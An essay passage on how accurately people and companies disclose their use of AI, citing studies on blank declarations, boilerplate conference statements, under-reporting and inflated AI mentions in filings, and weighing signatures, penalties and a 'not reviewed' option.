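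At one British business school, 74% of students left a mandatory declaration of AI use blank, according to a survey cited in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026). Some may have used no AI, and others may have overlooked the form. Researchers seem more willing to disclose. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of research papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, although neither conference strictly enforced its rules. But 95 of the ICLR submissions contained exactly the same statement, which is very unlikely to have described how each paper was made.

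People can also misreport without meaning to. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that terms such as "substantial AI assistance" have no clear limits and that authors may discount help they received early in a project. It also predicts that the pressure to under-report will be greatest for important work, where authors have the most reputation to lose. If so, declarations about important work, which readers most need to be accurate, are the least reliable.

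*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compared American company filings from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025. The number of passages about AI grew about sixfold, but the number describing AI in actual use grew only about threefold, so their share fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. An investor who counted mentions of AI would greatly overestimate the growth in reported use.

### What a signature or a penalty changes

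None of these studies tested whether a named signature or a penalty makes declarations more accurate. A signature shows who is responsible and may make people take more care, but it doesn't give them more time, information or authority, so the consultant with eleven reports would still have only one hour for them.

How well a penalty deters false claims depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a publisher saves €200,000 a year by falsely claiming that people review its articles, and risks a fine of €1 million. With a 5% chance of detection each year, the expected fine is €50,000, so the false claim is profitable. At 30%, the expected fine is €300,000 and the claim loses money. Regulators could therefore achieve more by requiring seeded-error audits than by doubling the fine. They have no comparable test for declarations about who wrote a text. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that disclosure duties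 can't be enforced unless someone can verify the disclosure, and that otherwise reviewers must treat every submission as possibly AI-generated, which makes honest work harder to review too.

A reviewer whose employer docks her pay for every missed error has a reason to reject too much and to hide mistakes she discovers later. Punishing false claims of review makes more sense, provided she can safely admit she didn't check something. If the form offers only "approve" and "reject", an overloaded reviewer has to stop the work or sign for a check she didn't make. A third option, "not reviewed", would let her report this accurately and show the firm how much of its output nobody had time to check.
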